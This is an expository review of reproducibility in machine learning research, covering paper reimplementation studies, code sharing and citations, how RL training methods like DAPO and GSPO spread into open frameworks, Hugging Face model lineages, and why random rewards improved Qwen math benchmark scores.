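For machine learning, the outcomes came from earlier work by the same researcher. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reimplement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at their authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For claimed improvements of several orders of magnitude, he accepted a result of the same order, so a 300-fold speed-up would confirm a claim of 700-fold. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

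Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper. The strongest predictor of success was how many times he had to read the paper before he could implement the method, and he reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. He was also more likely to reproduce papers that specified their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. For 50 papers, he also wrote to the authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors didn't. He reproduced none of the papers that required a computing cluster, although he had access to one. Much current AI research requires clusters, so his overall success rate may not apply to it.

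When Raff applied his citation model to these papers in 2022, the reproduced ones had higher citation rates and were more likely to follow a pattern of runaway growth. Released code, more tables and more references per page were each separately associated with more citations. The model explained 31% of the variation.

Selection bias in the sample could produce this result. Raff chose papers that interested him, many of them for a machine-learning library he was writing, and he began with widely used methods. Other people had already reimplemented those methods, and he could consult lecture notes about them. Popular papers may therefore have been easier to reproduce because they were popular. He was also the only person who tried to reproduce the papers, so a "failure" means that one person with his background did not succeed.

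Influential papers probably attract more attempts at reproduction too. The simulation in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* assumes that a study's chance of a replication attempt rises with its citations. If so, any sample of papers that people have tried to reproduce would contain few obscure ones. However, high citation counts don't guarantee an attempt. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found a suitable replication for only 24 of the 89 highly cited clinical studies it identified.

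### Released code and citations

Data on reimplementing AI papers published since 2017 are scarce, but there is newer evidence on code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, analysed papers from five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences between 2021 and 2025. Papers with public code had more than twice as many citations as those without, by both mean and median. Hicsonmez and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. The papers without code include theoretical ones, which have less code to release. Well-resourced teams may also be better able both to publish code and to attract readers.

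*Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026) found something similar in AI for healthcare. Wu and colleagues collected 528 papers from three specialist conferences and 2,082 from the medical database PubMed, covering 2018 to 2024. Papers that used public data and shared code averaged 110% more citations than papers that did neither. But the two groups' citation counts overlapped so much that, according to Wu and colleagues, an individual academic might not notice the difference.

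Wu and colleagues also report that 74% of the papers used private data or shared no code, which is probably too high. They searched for the names of well-known datasets and for links to code, then checked 30 papers by hand. Half of the 30 used public data, while the search had found only a third.

Hicsonmez and colleagues report that code sharing fell markedly at all five conferences in 2025, after years of growth. The shares of papers that shared code, based on their counts, are listed below in the order the conferences took place that year. The earlier edition is from 2024, except for ICCV, which meets every two years.

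| Conference | Training code, earlier edition | Training code, 2025 | Any code, earlier edition | Any code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR (April) | 49% | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| CVPR (June) | 43% | 39% | 46% | 44% |
| ICML (July) | 41% | 39% | 44% | 44% |
| ICCV (October) | 46% | 35% | 48% | 41% |
| NeurIPS (December) | 47% | 36% | 51% | 49% |

Training code became less common at every conference, but the share of papers with any code was flat at ICLR and rose very slightly at ICML. Without the training code, a reader who has the test code and the trained model can check a score but not how the authors obtained it.

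The largest falls in training code were at the two most recent conferences, which may be because authors often release code late. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked up citations in January 2026, about a month after NeurIPS. If they checked the code at around the same time, some of the missing repositories may have appeared since. The NeurIPS figures also look odd because the number of supposed code links that failed rose from 858 to 2,067 in one year. A language model picked out these links, so some may never have been links to code. The evidence for a lasting decline is therefore weak until someone repeats the count.

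### Does released code discourage reimplementation?

Released code lets people adopt a method quickly and makes it easier to add to shared training software. Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, argue that it also gives researchers less reason to describe their methods completely. Without code, anyone who wants to use a method has to reimplement it from its description. If it doesn't work as described, they will either drop it or press its authors for the missing details. When the code is available, they can use the method without testing the description.

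Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, a 2013 method that represents words as lists of numbers. It became very popular through its released code, but the code follows different steps from those in the paper, and nobody documented this publicly for six years. Raff and Farris know of no successful reimplementation from the paper alone. They also discuss Adam, a common method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Many people have reimplemented Adam, but neither its paper nor its code explains how its inventors chose the default settings. Later researchers improved results considerably by correcting some of the details.

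Raff and Farris argue that people can't easily check a paper by reading its code, because code is harder to understand than clear prose. They add that a reviewer who runs the code learns only that it works, not that it matches the paper. For example, rerunning the original code and settings for the LoRA variants whose gains vanish under fair tuning could reproduce those gains perfectly.

But word2vec also supports the other side, because Siddharth Bhat, who documented the mismatch in 2019, could compare the paper with its released code. Without that code, people who failed to reimplement word2vec might have blamed themselves. Some mistakes are visible only in code. Hicsonmez and colleagues give the example of training a model on its test data without saying so in the paper.

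In his 255 attempts to reimplement papers, Raff found no significant relation between released code and success, so there is no sign that authors who share code describe their methods any better or worse. His data don't show whether released code makes other people less likely to attempt a reimplementation, which is Raff and Farris's central claim. They admit that they are unsure how to test it, and they don't argue that sharing code is bad. Their case is persuasive as a warning against treating code as proof of a result, but much less so as a reason to withhold it.

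The warning matters more when many papers depend on the same code. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted how often the repositories behind conference papers acknowledged earlier ones. The most acknowledged 20% received 81.5% of all acknowledgements. An undetected mistake in one of these repositories could affect a lot of later work.

### What conferences have tried

NeurIPS started a reproducibility programme in 2019. Authors completed a checklist about their methods when submitting a paper, and a separate challenge invited independent checks of accepted papers' claims. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, the challenge covered 173 of 1,427 accepted papers, or 12%. This is the participation rate, not the share of papers that passed.

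NeurIPS, ICLR, CVPR and ICCV now encourage authors to submit code but don't require reviewers to read it. Code sharing at NeurIPS rose from 38% of papers in 2021 to 51% in 2024. ICML had a similar rise over the same period, from 31% to 44%, so the increase at NeurIPS can't be due entirely to the NeurIPS programme.

Requiring researchers to share code may do more. Wu and colleagues found many more code links in papers from healthcare conferences that require sharing than in PubMed papers, fewer than 20% of which had one. But researchers who already intend to share their code may prefer those conferences, and a link doesn't guarantee that the code runs or is complete.

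Raff and Farris criticise conferences for relying on checkboxes without testing whether these improve reproducibility. They want every conference to have a track for research on reproducibility, with clear instructions for its reviewers. In 2022 they knew of only one conference with such a track, SIGIR, which covers information retrieval. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has since introduced badges for reproducible papers and a track for reports that check papers it has already published.

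Hicsonmez and colleagues propose an easier check, in which authors submit their experiment logs, their models' outputs and the code that calculates the scores, and a reviewer confirms that these match the paper. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, a short scoring script took about 5 minutes to check and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. The check would catch errors in calculating or copying a score, but not forged outputs, and it would not test whether the method works as described.

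### AI systems that reproduce papers

Raff's longest successful reimplementation took four and a half years of intermittent work. An AI system that could turn a paper into working code would make the test that Raff and Farris value much less work, and researchers could apply it to obscure papers as well as famous ones.

An early attempt is Paper2Code, a 2025 system in which several language-model agents write code from the text of a paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that it achieved a replication rate of roughly 45% on PaperBench, a benchmark of AI systems' ability to reproduce AI research. This isn't comparable with the 63.5% that Raff achieved by hand, because he counted whole papers, whereas a benchmark that gives partial credit can produce a score of 45% even if no paper is fully reproduced. The papers and the standards of success were different too. AI systems have become much better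 at programming since 2025, so the score is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

Paper2Code also used a language model to judge how well a repository matches its paper, and Hicsonmez and colleagues describe the model's performance as close to a human's. Checking existing code against a paper is easier than writing the code, so conferences may be able to use checking tools sooner than tools that write code. Such a tool might have found the mismatch in word2vec long before 2019. Wu and colleagues warn that language models alone may not be reliable judges of reproducibility, but they expect systems that can also run software to do better.

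If an AI system failed to reproduce a paper, either the paper or the system could be at fault. Similarly, Raff kept his list of failed papers private because one person's failure doesn't prove that a paper is wrong. He also excluded any paper whose code he had seen before reproducing it, but a language model may have seen the authors' code during training. It could then repeat their mistakes and appear to confirm their results.

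## Which published training methods reach the software that others use?

Even when authors release their code, other people may never run it. People who train language models usually use a training framework, which is shared software with a fixed set of built-in methods. Using a built-in method takes a line or two of configuration, while using any other requires substantial programming. Adding a method to a framework's main code, called framework inclusion here, therefore makes the method much easier to use.

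Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, measured how often published reinforcement learning (RL) methods reach the software that others use. In this kind of training, a language model writes several answers to a problem, software scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Pan traced methods from papers posted between January 2025 and June 2026 into seven open frameworks. The study is a single-author technical report in its first version, but Pan released the data and code so that others can check the count.

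### From 6,939 papers to 37 methods

The seven frameworks are verl (from ByteDance), TRL (Hugging Face), NeMo-RL (NVIDIA), ROLL (Alibaba), slime (Z.ai), AReaL and OpenRLHF. Each offers several RL algorithms and has at least 2,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Four other frameworks met the same criteria but would have added only two methods to the total.

Pan began with 139,135 computer-science papers from the preprint server arXiv and kept the 6,939 whose title or abstract mentioned both language models and RL. Of these, 1,598 proposed a general method. A method counted as general if it was the paper's main contribution and its authors presented it for RL with language models at large, not for one task or domain. The reviewer checked 200 papers manually and agreed with the label for 188. Labels based on abstracts can miss methods described only in a paper's body,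 but Pan estimates that counting these would lower the inclusion rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Frameworks keep a dated history of every change to their code. Pan's software read every version of the places where each framework lists its algorithms and recorded when an option appeared, disappeared or became a default. The same method often has different names in different frameworks, so Pan matched the names to a catalogue of 65 methods. For example, the option named `clip_ratio_high` in verl is `epsilon_high` in TRL. A second search, for the papers' arXiv identifiers anywhere in the code, found nine general methods that the first had missed.

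By October 2026, 37 of the 1,598 general methods (2.3%) had reached at least one framework. Seven were in three or more, and only one was part of a framework's default settings. The true number may be a little higher, because both searches could miss a method added under an unfamiliar name and without a citation to its paper.

Pan also grouped the methods by the quarter their papers appeared and counted how many reached a framework within 180 days. That number stayed between 5 and 7 in all five quarters with enough follow-up, while the number of general methods rose from 72 to 386, so the share included within 180 days fell from 6.9% to 1.3%. The counts are small, but if inclusions had kept pace with papers, they would have risen from 5 to about 27, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Maintainers may have time for only a handful of new methods each quarter, or the extra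 papers may mostly propose minor variants that few people need, and Pan's counts are consistent with either explanation.

Inclusions appear to have grown from 3 in the first quarter of 2025 to 10 in the fourth, by date of arrival. Some of this growth would have appeared even if maintainers had behaved the same way all year, because Pan counted only papers posted since January 2025, and there were very few of those to include in the first quarter.

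Frameworks that adopted a method usually did so quickly. The median time from a paper's first version to a framework's main code was about 30 days, and in five cases the code arrived before the paper. Pan counted 114 additions of recent methods to individual frameworks. Maintainers later removed only four, although none of the additions was as much as two years old.

### The raised ceiling in DAPO

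One of the most widely included changes, which alters a single number, comes from *DAPO* (2025). The paper describes an RL system that researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong built on verl and tested on mathematics problems.

RL methods for language models commonly limit how far one round of training can move the model. Suppose the model gave a token (a word or part of a word) the probability $\pi_{\text{old}}$ when it wrote an answer, and gives it $\pi_{\text{new}}$ after an update. Let $r = \pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}}$, and let $A$ be the answer's advantage, which is positive if the answer scored better than the average of its group. For each token, training tries to increase

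$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big).$$

The clip function leaves $r$ unchanged if it lies between the two bounds and otherwise replaces it with the nearer bound. Raising $r$ above $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ in a good answer therefore doesn't improve the training objective. Most earlier algorithms set both $\varepsilon$ values to 0.2.

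With this setting, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 in one round before the incentive stops. A token that starts at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The rule therefore holds back unusual choices much more than common ones. DAPO reports that in initial runs, the model's answers to some problems soon became nearly identical, which left training with little to compare.

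DAPO raised $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ from 0.2 to 0.28, a change called clip-higher. A rare token with probability 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 in one round, instead of 0.012. The difference compounds. If the token hit its ceiling every time, it would pass 0.5 after 16 rounds instead of 22. DAPO left $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2, because a looser lower bound would let training push the probability of rare tokens towards zero.

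On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model trained with the standard method scored 30% and one trained with the full DAPO system scored 50%. The researchers added their techniques one at a time. Clip-higher raised the score from 36% to 38%, while dynamic sampling, which replaces problems that the model always solves or always fails, raised it from 42% to 50%. The gain from each technique might have been different if they had been added in another order.

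According to Pan, clip-higher reached its first framework within a day, and all seven frameworks now have it. Dynamic sampling took 17 days to reach its first framework and is now in six. It had the larger reported gain but spread slightly less widely, perhaps because it changes how a framework generates answers, whereas clip-higher only splits one setting into two.

### GSPO reaches five frameworks within a week

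Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, changed what the ratio measures. The standard method at the time was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives every token its own ratio. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses a single ratio for the whole answer. If the answer has $n$ tokens with ratios $r_1$ to $r_n$, then

$$s = (r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n)^{1/n},$$

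which is their geometric mean. For example, if an answer has three tokens with ratios of 1.5, 1 and 2/3, two of them lie outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. But the three numbers multiply to 1, so $s$ is 1, and GSPO treats the answer as if the model had not changed.

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, wanted to stop the training of mixture-of-experts models from collapsing. These models use only some of their parts, called experts, for each token. In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, about 10% of the experts that processed a given answer changed after every update. This made the ratios for single tokens fluctuate, while the probability of the whole answer was much steadier. The team had previously avoided this problem by recording which experts the model used and forcing it to use them again. GSPO made this unnecessary and outperformed a tuned version of GRPO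 in their tests. The team had also used GSPO to train the latest Qwen3 models.

TRL added GSPO three days after the paper appeared, and verl, OpenRLHF, ROLL and slime added it within a week. All seven frameworks now include it, though NeMo-RL's developers withdrew their first version after a day and restored it four days later with corrected tests. In the same month as the GSPO paper, 43 other papers proposed general RL methods, and only two of those methods have been added to any of the seven frameworks.

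The maintainers also learned from one another. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to the papers behind TRL's methods, shows how to set up GSPO with a few lines of configuration. A link next to one of the values leads to a discussion in verl, where its contributors had found out which setting the Qwen team used.

An outside team could hardly reproduce a result on large models in three days, so the maintainers must have relied mainly on the paper, the reputation of the Qwen team, or its use of GSPO in Qwen3. Later work raised doubts about why GSPO works. In one experiment, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) kept GSPO's cut-off for answers that had changed too much but stopped weighting the remaining answers by $s$. The training curves with and without the weighting mostly overlapped, which suggests that it contributes little. This was a preliminary test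 with one model and one set of mathematics problems, and it gives no reason to think that GSPO doesn't work.

Other researchers have used both methods. *ACLArena* (2026), on training AI agents in several stages, uses GSPO throughout, and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO in all of its RL stages. Researchers have also built new methods on GSPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) modifies GSPO's formula, and the modified version was in TRL four days after publication.

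### How included papers differ from the rest

DAPO trained a model with 32 billion parameters, and GSPO trained one with 30 billion. Experiments of this size are much more common among papers whose methods reached a framework. Pan compared all 31 general methods from 2025 that had reached a framework with 150 randomly chosen ones from the same quarters that hadn't. The people who recorded each paper's features did not know which group it belonged to. The percentages for each feature leave out papers that didn't state it.

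| Feature of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model of 30 billion parameters or more | 41% (12 of 29) | 10% (14 of 141) |
| Changed a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29% (9 of 31) | 9% (13 of 149) |
| Added a training stage or model | 26% | 53% |
| Had an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
| Responded to an observed training failure | 84% | 70% |
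| Linked to its training code in the first version | 44% | 44% |

The loss is the formula that training tries to minimise, and clip-higher, which changes it slightly, is a typical example of the second row. Pan singled out the first two rows because they had the largest ratios among the features that enough papers shared. Choosing the biggest gaps after seeing the results makes them look more certain than they are. The gap in model size is still probably too large to be a fluke, since chance alone would produce one like it less than once in 1,000 comparisons. For small changes to the loss, chance would produce such a gap 4 times in 1,000, which is less reassuring when there were a dozen or so features to choose from.

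Little of either gap comes from companies adding their own papers to their own frameworks. Without papers from companies that maintain a framework, large models still appear in 32% of included papers and 8% of the others, and small changes appear in 29% and 10%. The gap in model size also persists among papers with an industry author. But the comparison is observational, and teams that can afford large experiments may also be better known or test more thoroughly. Gnewuch and Ruas's comparison of citations by funder has the same problem.

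Large experiments might also help directly, by exposing problems that small ones don't. Most of the widely included methods address failures that occur in long or large training runs, such as the collapse of mixture-of-experts models. A team that trains only small models may never encounter these failures, let alone show that it can fix them.

Small changes are convenient for users, who can combine a new setting with everything else in the framework, but they are not necessarily less work for the programmer. Among the methods that contributors added to the frameworks, changing a coefficient took a median of 88 lines of code, adding a term to the loss took 80, and changing the training process took 141.

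The equal figures for released code are more surprising, because papers with public code tend to have more citations. This may be because someone has to rewrite a method to fit a framework whether or not the original code is public. Released code would then help readers try a method on its own but make little difference to whether a framework includes it.

Adoption also varied by type of method. Of the 187 methods that change the clipping, correct for outdated answers or alter how the loss is averaged, 10 reached a framework. Of the 554 that change which answers the model samples or how credit is assigned to the steps within an answer, 4 did. Some of this difference may be artificial, because users can implement many methods of the second kind in their own code, which Pan didn't check.

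### Maintainers see few proposals

To test whether the inclusion rate is so low because maintainers reject most methods, Pan downloaded all 26,960 public issues (problem reports or requests), pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and discussions from the seven frameworks. Of the 1,561 general methods that no framework had included, maintainers had declined only 8 and redirected another 4, for example to a separate repository.

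Pan found no link, identifier or full title for 1,500 of the 1,561 methods (96%). Of the other 61, contributors had submitted code for 25, users had requested 15, and 21 were mentioned only in passing. An additional search by method name lowered the 96% only to about 95%. Some of the methods with no mention may have come up in private chats or companies' internal discussions, which leave no public trace.

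The 40 proposed methods and the 37 successful ones total 77, so nearly half got in. A method therefore seems far more likely to be included once somebody proposes it. But proposing all the others might not get half of them included, because people presumably propose the methods they find most useful, and maintainers added some of the successful ones themselves.

Proposals that fail often do so through neglect. Of the 28 unsuccessful pull requests, 17 were still open after a median of 196 days, and 13 of those had no reply from a maintainer, which Pan approximates as anyone who had previously merged code into the framework. Nobody except the proposer and automated reviewers replied to 14 of the 28, compared with 17 of the 88 successful pull requests for recent methods. Showing training results made no visible difference, since contributors did so in 30% of the successful pull requests and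 32% of the unsuccessful ones.

Paper authors rarely add their methods to frameworks themselves. The methods in three or more frameworks were added to them 70 times in total, and the paper's authors committed the code only 6 times. Named people outside the author list did so 40 times, and most of the remaining contributors could not be identified. Wide inclusion therefore depends on other people reading a paper and deciding that it is worth their time.

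The frameworks also have very different rules. TRL accounts for 10 of the 12 refusals and redirections. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) describes a stable core and an experimental section, where new methods can change or disappear at any time. TRL's maintainers say that refusing immature methods would make TRL irrelevant within months, but that putting every method in the core would break other people's software. They decide whether to move a method into the core by weighing the work of maintaining it against how much it is actually used. Hugging Face's *Experimental*, which sets out the steps for promotion, requires a stable interface and clear interest or adoption from the community.

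These decisions affect a lot of people. TRL had about 3 million downloads a month in March 2026, compared with about 100,000 for verl. The popular packages Unsloth and Axolotl also build on TRL. Downloads include automated installations, so they don't directly measure the number of users.

*Contributing to slime* says that slime's roadmap must first match the internal requirements of Z.ai, which employs the maintainers and uses slime to train its GLM models. The maintainers accept only features that they can check through automated tests or routine training, and they ask people who want to publish a complete reproduction of an algorithm to do so elsewhere. At verl, regular contributors opened only 1 of the 27 pull requests that added recent methods, so newcomers have a real chance of getting a method in. But of the 20 proposals for other methods, 12 are still open and 7 lapsed.

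None of these frameworks has a waiting period or a citation threshold like scikit-learn's, but the way TRL's maintainers consider demand can still produce cumulative advantage. They count requests and reactions, and in one discussion they asked whether other frameworks already had the method. If the maintainers of several frameworks did the same, a method added early to one would be easier to get into the rest.

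Requests are also a weak sign of demand, because even the most requested method, dynamic sampling, had only 8 across all seven frameworks in 21 months. Pan also searched 7,075 issues and discussions for reports of training failures and found only 48. None mentioned sparse rewards, the problem that the largest number of general methods (218) try to solve. Twelve said that the software that generates a model's answers and the software that trains it assigned different probabilities to the same token, a problem that only 20 general methods address. Researchers may be neglecting a common practical problem, but the reports are limited evidence of this because users rarely diagnose their failures in public, and 23 of the 48 reports gave no cause.

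### What the makers of large models report using

A framework can include a method that nobody uses. To partly check whether developers use the methods, Pan read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters and looked for the 13 recent methods that are in three or more frameworks. Developers reported using 8 of these methods. Averaging the loss over tokens was the most common, appearing in three reports, while clip-higher and GSPO appeared in one each. The developers of MiniMax-M1 tried clip-higher and decided against it.

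Individual reports mention few of the methods. Six of the 13 reports state that the developers used at least one, and three describe variants under other names. No report mentions using SAPO, GDPO or REINFORCE++, although each is in at least three frameworks. Large developers may still use these methods without disclosing it. The report on OpenAI's gpt-oss gives no detail about its RL methods, and two of the other models predate most of the methods. Pan also selected only reports that mention RL in their title or abstract, which excluded the report on Qwen3, the model family whose training used GSPO.

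The developers of only four of the 13 models say they trained with one of the seven frameworks. Most of the others used in-house systems, so a method's inclusion in an open framework can't by itself explain why they used it.

Frameworks can also adopt methods from large developers. MiniMax introduced a method called CISPO in its report on MiniMax-M1, and six frameworks now include it. CISPO reached the first of them more slowly than GSPO did, after up to 135 days. TRL's maintainers added it later, in a change named after a large study that had compared RL methods.

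## How do a few open models become the base of later research?

Researchers need a model to try a training method on, but few can afford to build a large one from scratch. They usually download a base model that somebody else has trained and modify it. The main source is Hugging Face's website, which hosts about two million models and keeps a partial record of which models were built from which others.

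Developers derive new models from existing ones in four main ways. They can fine-tune all of a model's parameters, or train an adapter for it, such as LoRA. They can merge two or more models by combining their parameters, for instance by averaging them, so a merged model has several parents. They can also quantise a model, storing each parameter less precisely to save memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

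A developer who uploads a derived model can name its parent in the model card, the page that describes a model and its uses. Hugging Face stores this as a tag. For a fine-tuned model, the tag is `base_model:finetune:` followed by the parent's name.

Derived models tend to share the strengths and weaknesses of the models they are built from. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) predicted how 2,934 models would perform on six benchmarks. When they included each model's ancestry, the correlation between predicted and actual scores rose by up to 7–10 percentage points. A popular base model can therefore pass on its peculiarities to the many models derived from it.

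### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the tags to draw family trees of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. One small tree starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which has 146 descendants over five generations. Granite has 18 children, 13 of them quantised copies and five fine-tuned models. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own.

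Most large trees are also wide and shallow, although some lines of descent reach nearly 40 generations. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, and about 120 million pairs of fine-tuned models with the same parent. The average fine-tuned model therefore has roughly 1,250 siblings, so some parents must have more than a thousand children. Only 21% of fine-tuned models have a recorded grandparent, and 6% a great-grandparent. This suggests that developers mostly fine-tune a well-known original rather than one another's versions.

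Some traits change in a consistent direction from parent models to the models derived from them. About 15% of derived models have a different licence from their parent, and the change is usually from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. For example, models derived from those under Google's Gemma licence often have an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. The Gemma licence requires developers to pass its terms on, so some of these changes may break it. Derived models also list fewer languages than their parents, and the lists shift towards English.

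Derived models also tend to have less documentation. A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and about 30% of derived models have cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". A researcher who picks a model several generations removed from the original may therefore have trouble finding out how its developer trained it.

The trees include only the links that developers reported. Different sizes of the same model also count as separate families, so the Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters each start their own tree. Counting by tree therefore understates how much the field depends on a single developer.

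### Who supplies the models

Downloads give a rough idea of which models people use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They counted each user at most once a day. For their main comparisons, they ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses.

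Longpre and colleagues found that 0.3% of the 851,000 models in their study accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. These were the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week of the study.

The leading suppliers of open models have changed several times. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. The release of the image generator Stable Diffusion then led thousands of individuals and online groups to publish their own versions, and downloads became less concentrated. They began to concentrate again in 2025, mainly because of two Chinese developers. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Alibaba's Qwen team had 4.6%. Chinese developers together had 17.1%, slightly more than American developers, who had 15.8%.

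These shares understate the influence of the original developers, because a download of a repackaged model counts towards the repackager unless someone traces it back to the original, as Longpre and colleagues did in some of their analyses. The largest supplier of recent models, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads and mostly repackages other people's models. The ten most downloaded recent models include compressed versions of a Llama model from Meta and a Qwen model.

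The data end in August 2025, so the ranking may have changed since. Downloads are also weak evidence of which models researchers choose, because most of them probably have nothing to do with research.

### Random rewards that improved Qwen

There is better evidence for open research on reinforcement learning. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls Qwen the "de facto choice" for this work and cites ten recent studies whose conclusions rest mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training in mathematics.

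Shao and colleagues tested how much the reward matters when researchers train this model. Normally, software gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. They replaced this rule with less and less informative ones, kept everything else the same and trained for 300 steps with GRPO. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, on which the model scored 49.4% before this training.

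| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | The most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct answers.

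Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other models, including Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2. The random and incorrect rewards almost never improved models outside the Qwen family, and some of these models got worse. OLMo2 improved substantially only when the reward depended on correct answers.

They also retested two published methods. One trains a model on its own majority answers to the test problems, and the other trains it on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on the other models. Researchers who test a new reward only on Qwen could therefore easily mistake a quirk of the model for a success of their method.

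### Why did random rewards work?

Shao and colleagues first suggested that training brings out a skill Qwen already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, though it cannot run it. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with spurious rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* attributes much of training's effect to this change.

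The change can't explain the whole gain, however. If the accuracy of each type of answer had stayed the same, moving from 65% to 90% code would have added

$$0.25 \times (60.9 - 28.0) \approx 8 \text{ points}.$$

Even a model that always wrote code would have gained only 11.5 points, about half of the 21.4 that Shao and colleagues observed, so something else must have improved too.

Part of the apparent gain from training may come from the way the model presents its answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, sharply lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to the level it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to claims that reinforcement learning improves reasoning, arguing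 that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a standard prompt.

Wu and colleagues' main explanation is contamination, meaning that the model was trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Neither model did so for any problem in LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark. Random rewards might therefore help Qwen to retrieve answers it has memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes the same explanation based on an analysis of the model's layers.

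To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, but random rewards did not reliably improve it. This fits the contamination explanation but doesn't prove it, because the new problems were long calculations, unlike those in MATH-500. Wu and colleagues also had to give partial credit for close answers because the model almost never got every decimal right.

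Shao and colleagues' own results support the same conclusion. On the 2025 problems of the AIME competition, which are newer than all the models' training data, training with rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On the 2024 problems, random rewards added 10.2 points.

A random reward should raise and lower the probability of each token equally often, so none of this explains how it can push a model in a particular direction. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the push to clipping, which limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. Once a token's probability has risen by 20%, clipping stops rewards from raising it further but still lets penalties lower it. The most probable tokens can't rise that far, so they gradually become more probable, as do the habits and memorised answers they belong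 to.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that either clipping or contamination explains why random rewards help. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and random rewards often worked better with clipping switched off. Random rewards also improved a distilled Llama model, one trained on a stronger model's outputs. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training collapsed. A smaller Qwen model, which may also have seen the benchmark, did not gain as much. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on how strong the model already is.

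The evidence against contamination is weaker than it looks. The paper acknowledges that both the Llama model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. It also reports gains for QwQ, but that model comes from the Qwen team.

Chen and colleagues' theory also has a gap: it may explain why a strong model's training is steadier under random rewards, but not why its score goes up. Suppose a model gives $G$ answers to a problem and $n$ of them are correct. Correct rewards favour the correct answers by a total of $n(G-n)/G$, and Chen and colleagues calculate that random rewards lose exactly this amount on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Random rewards therefore do less damage to a strong model, but only because it had less to learn from correct rewards.

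*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment on two versions of OLMo-2 7B. One came from the end of the first stage of training, and the other from 5 billion tokens into the next stage. The researchers trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but the results differed. Chance differences in which answers were rewarded can't explain this, so something about the starting model must matter.

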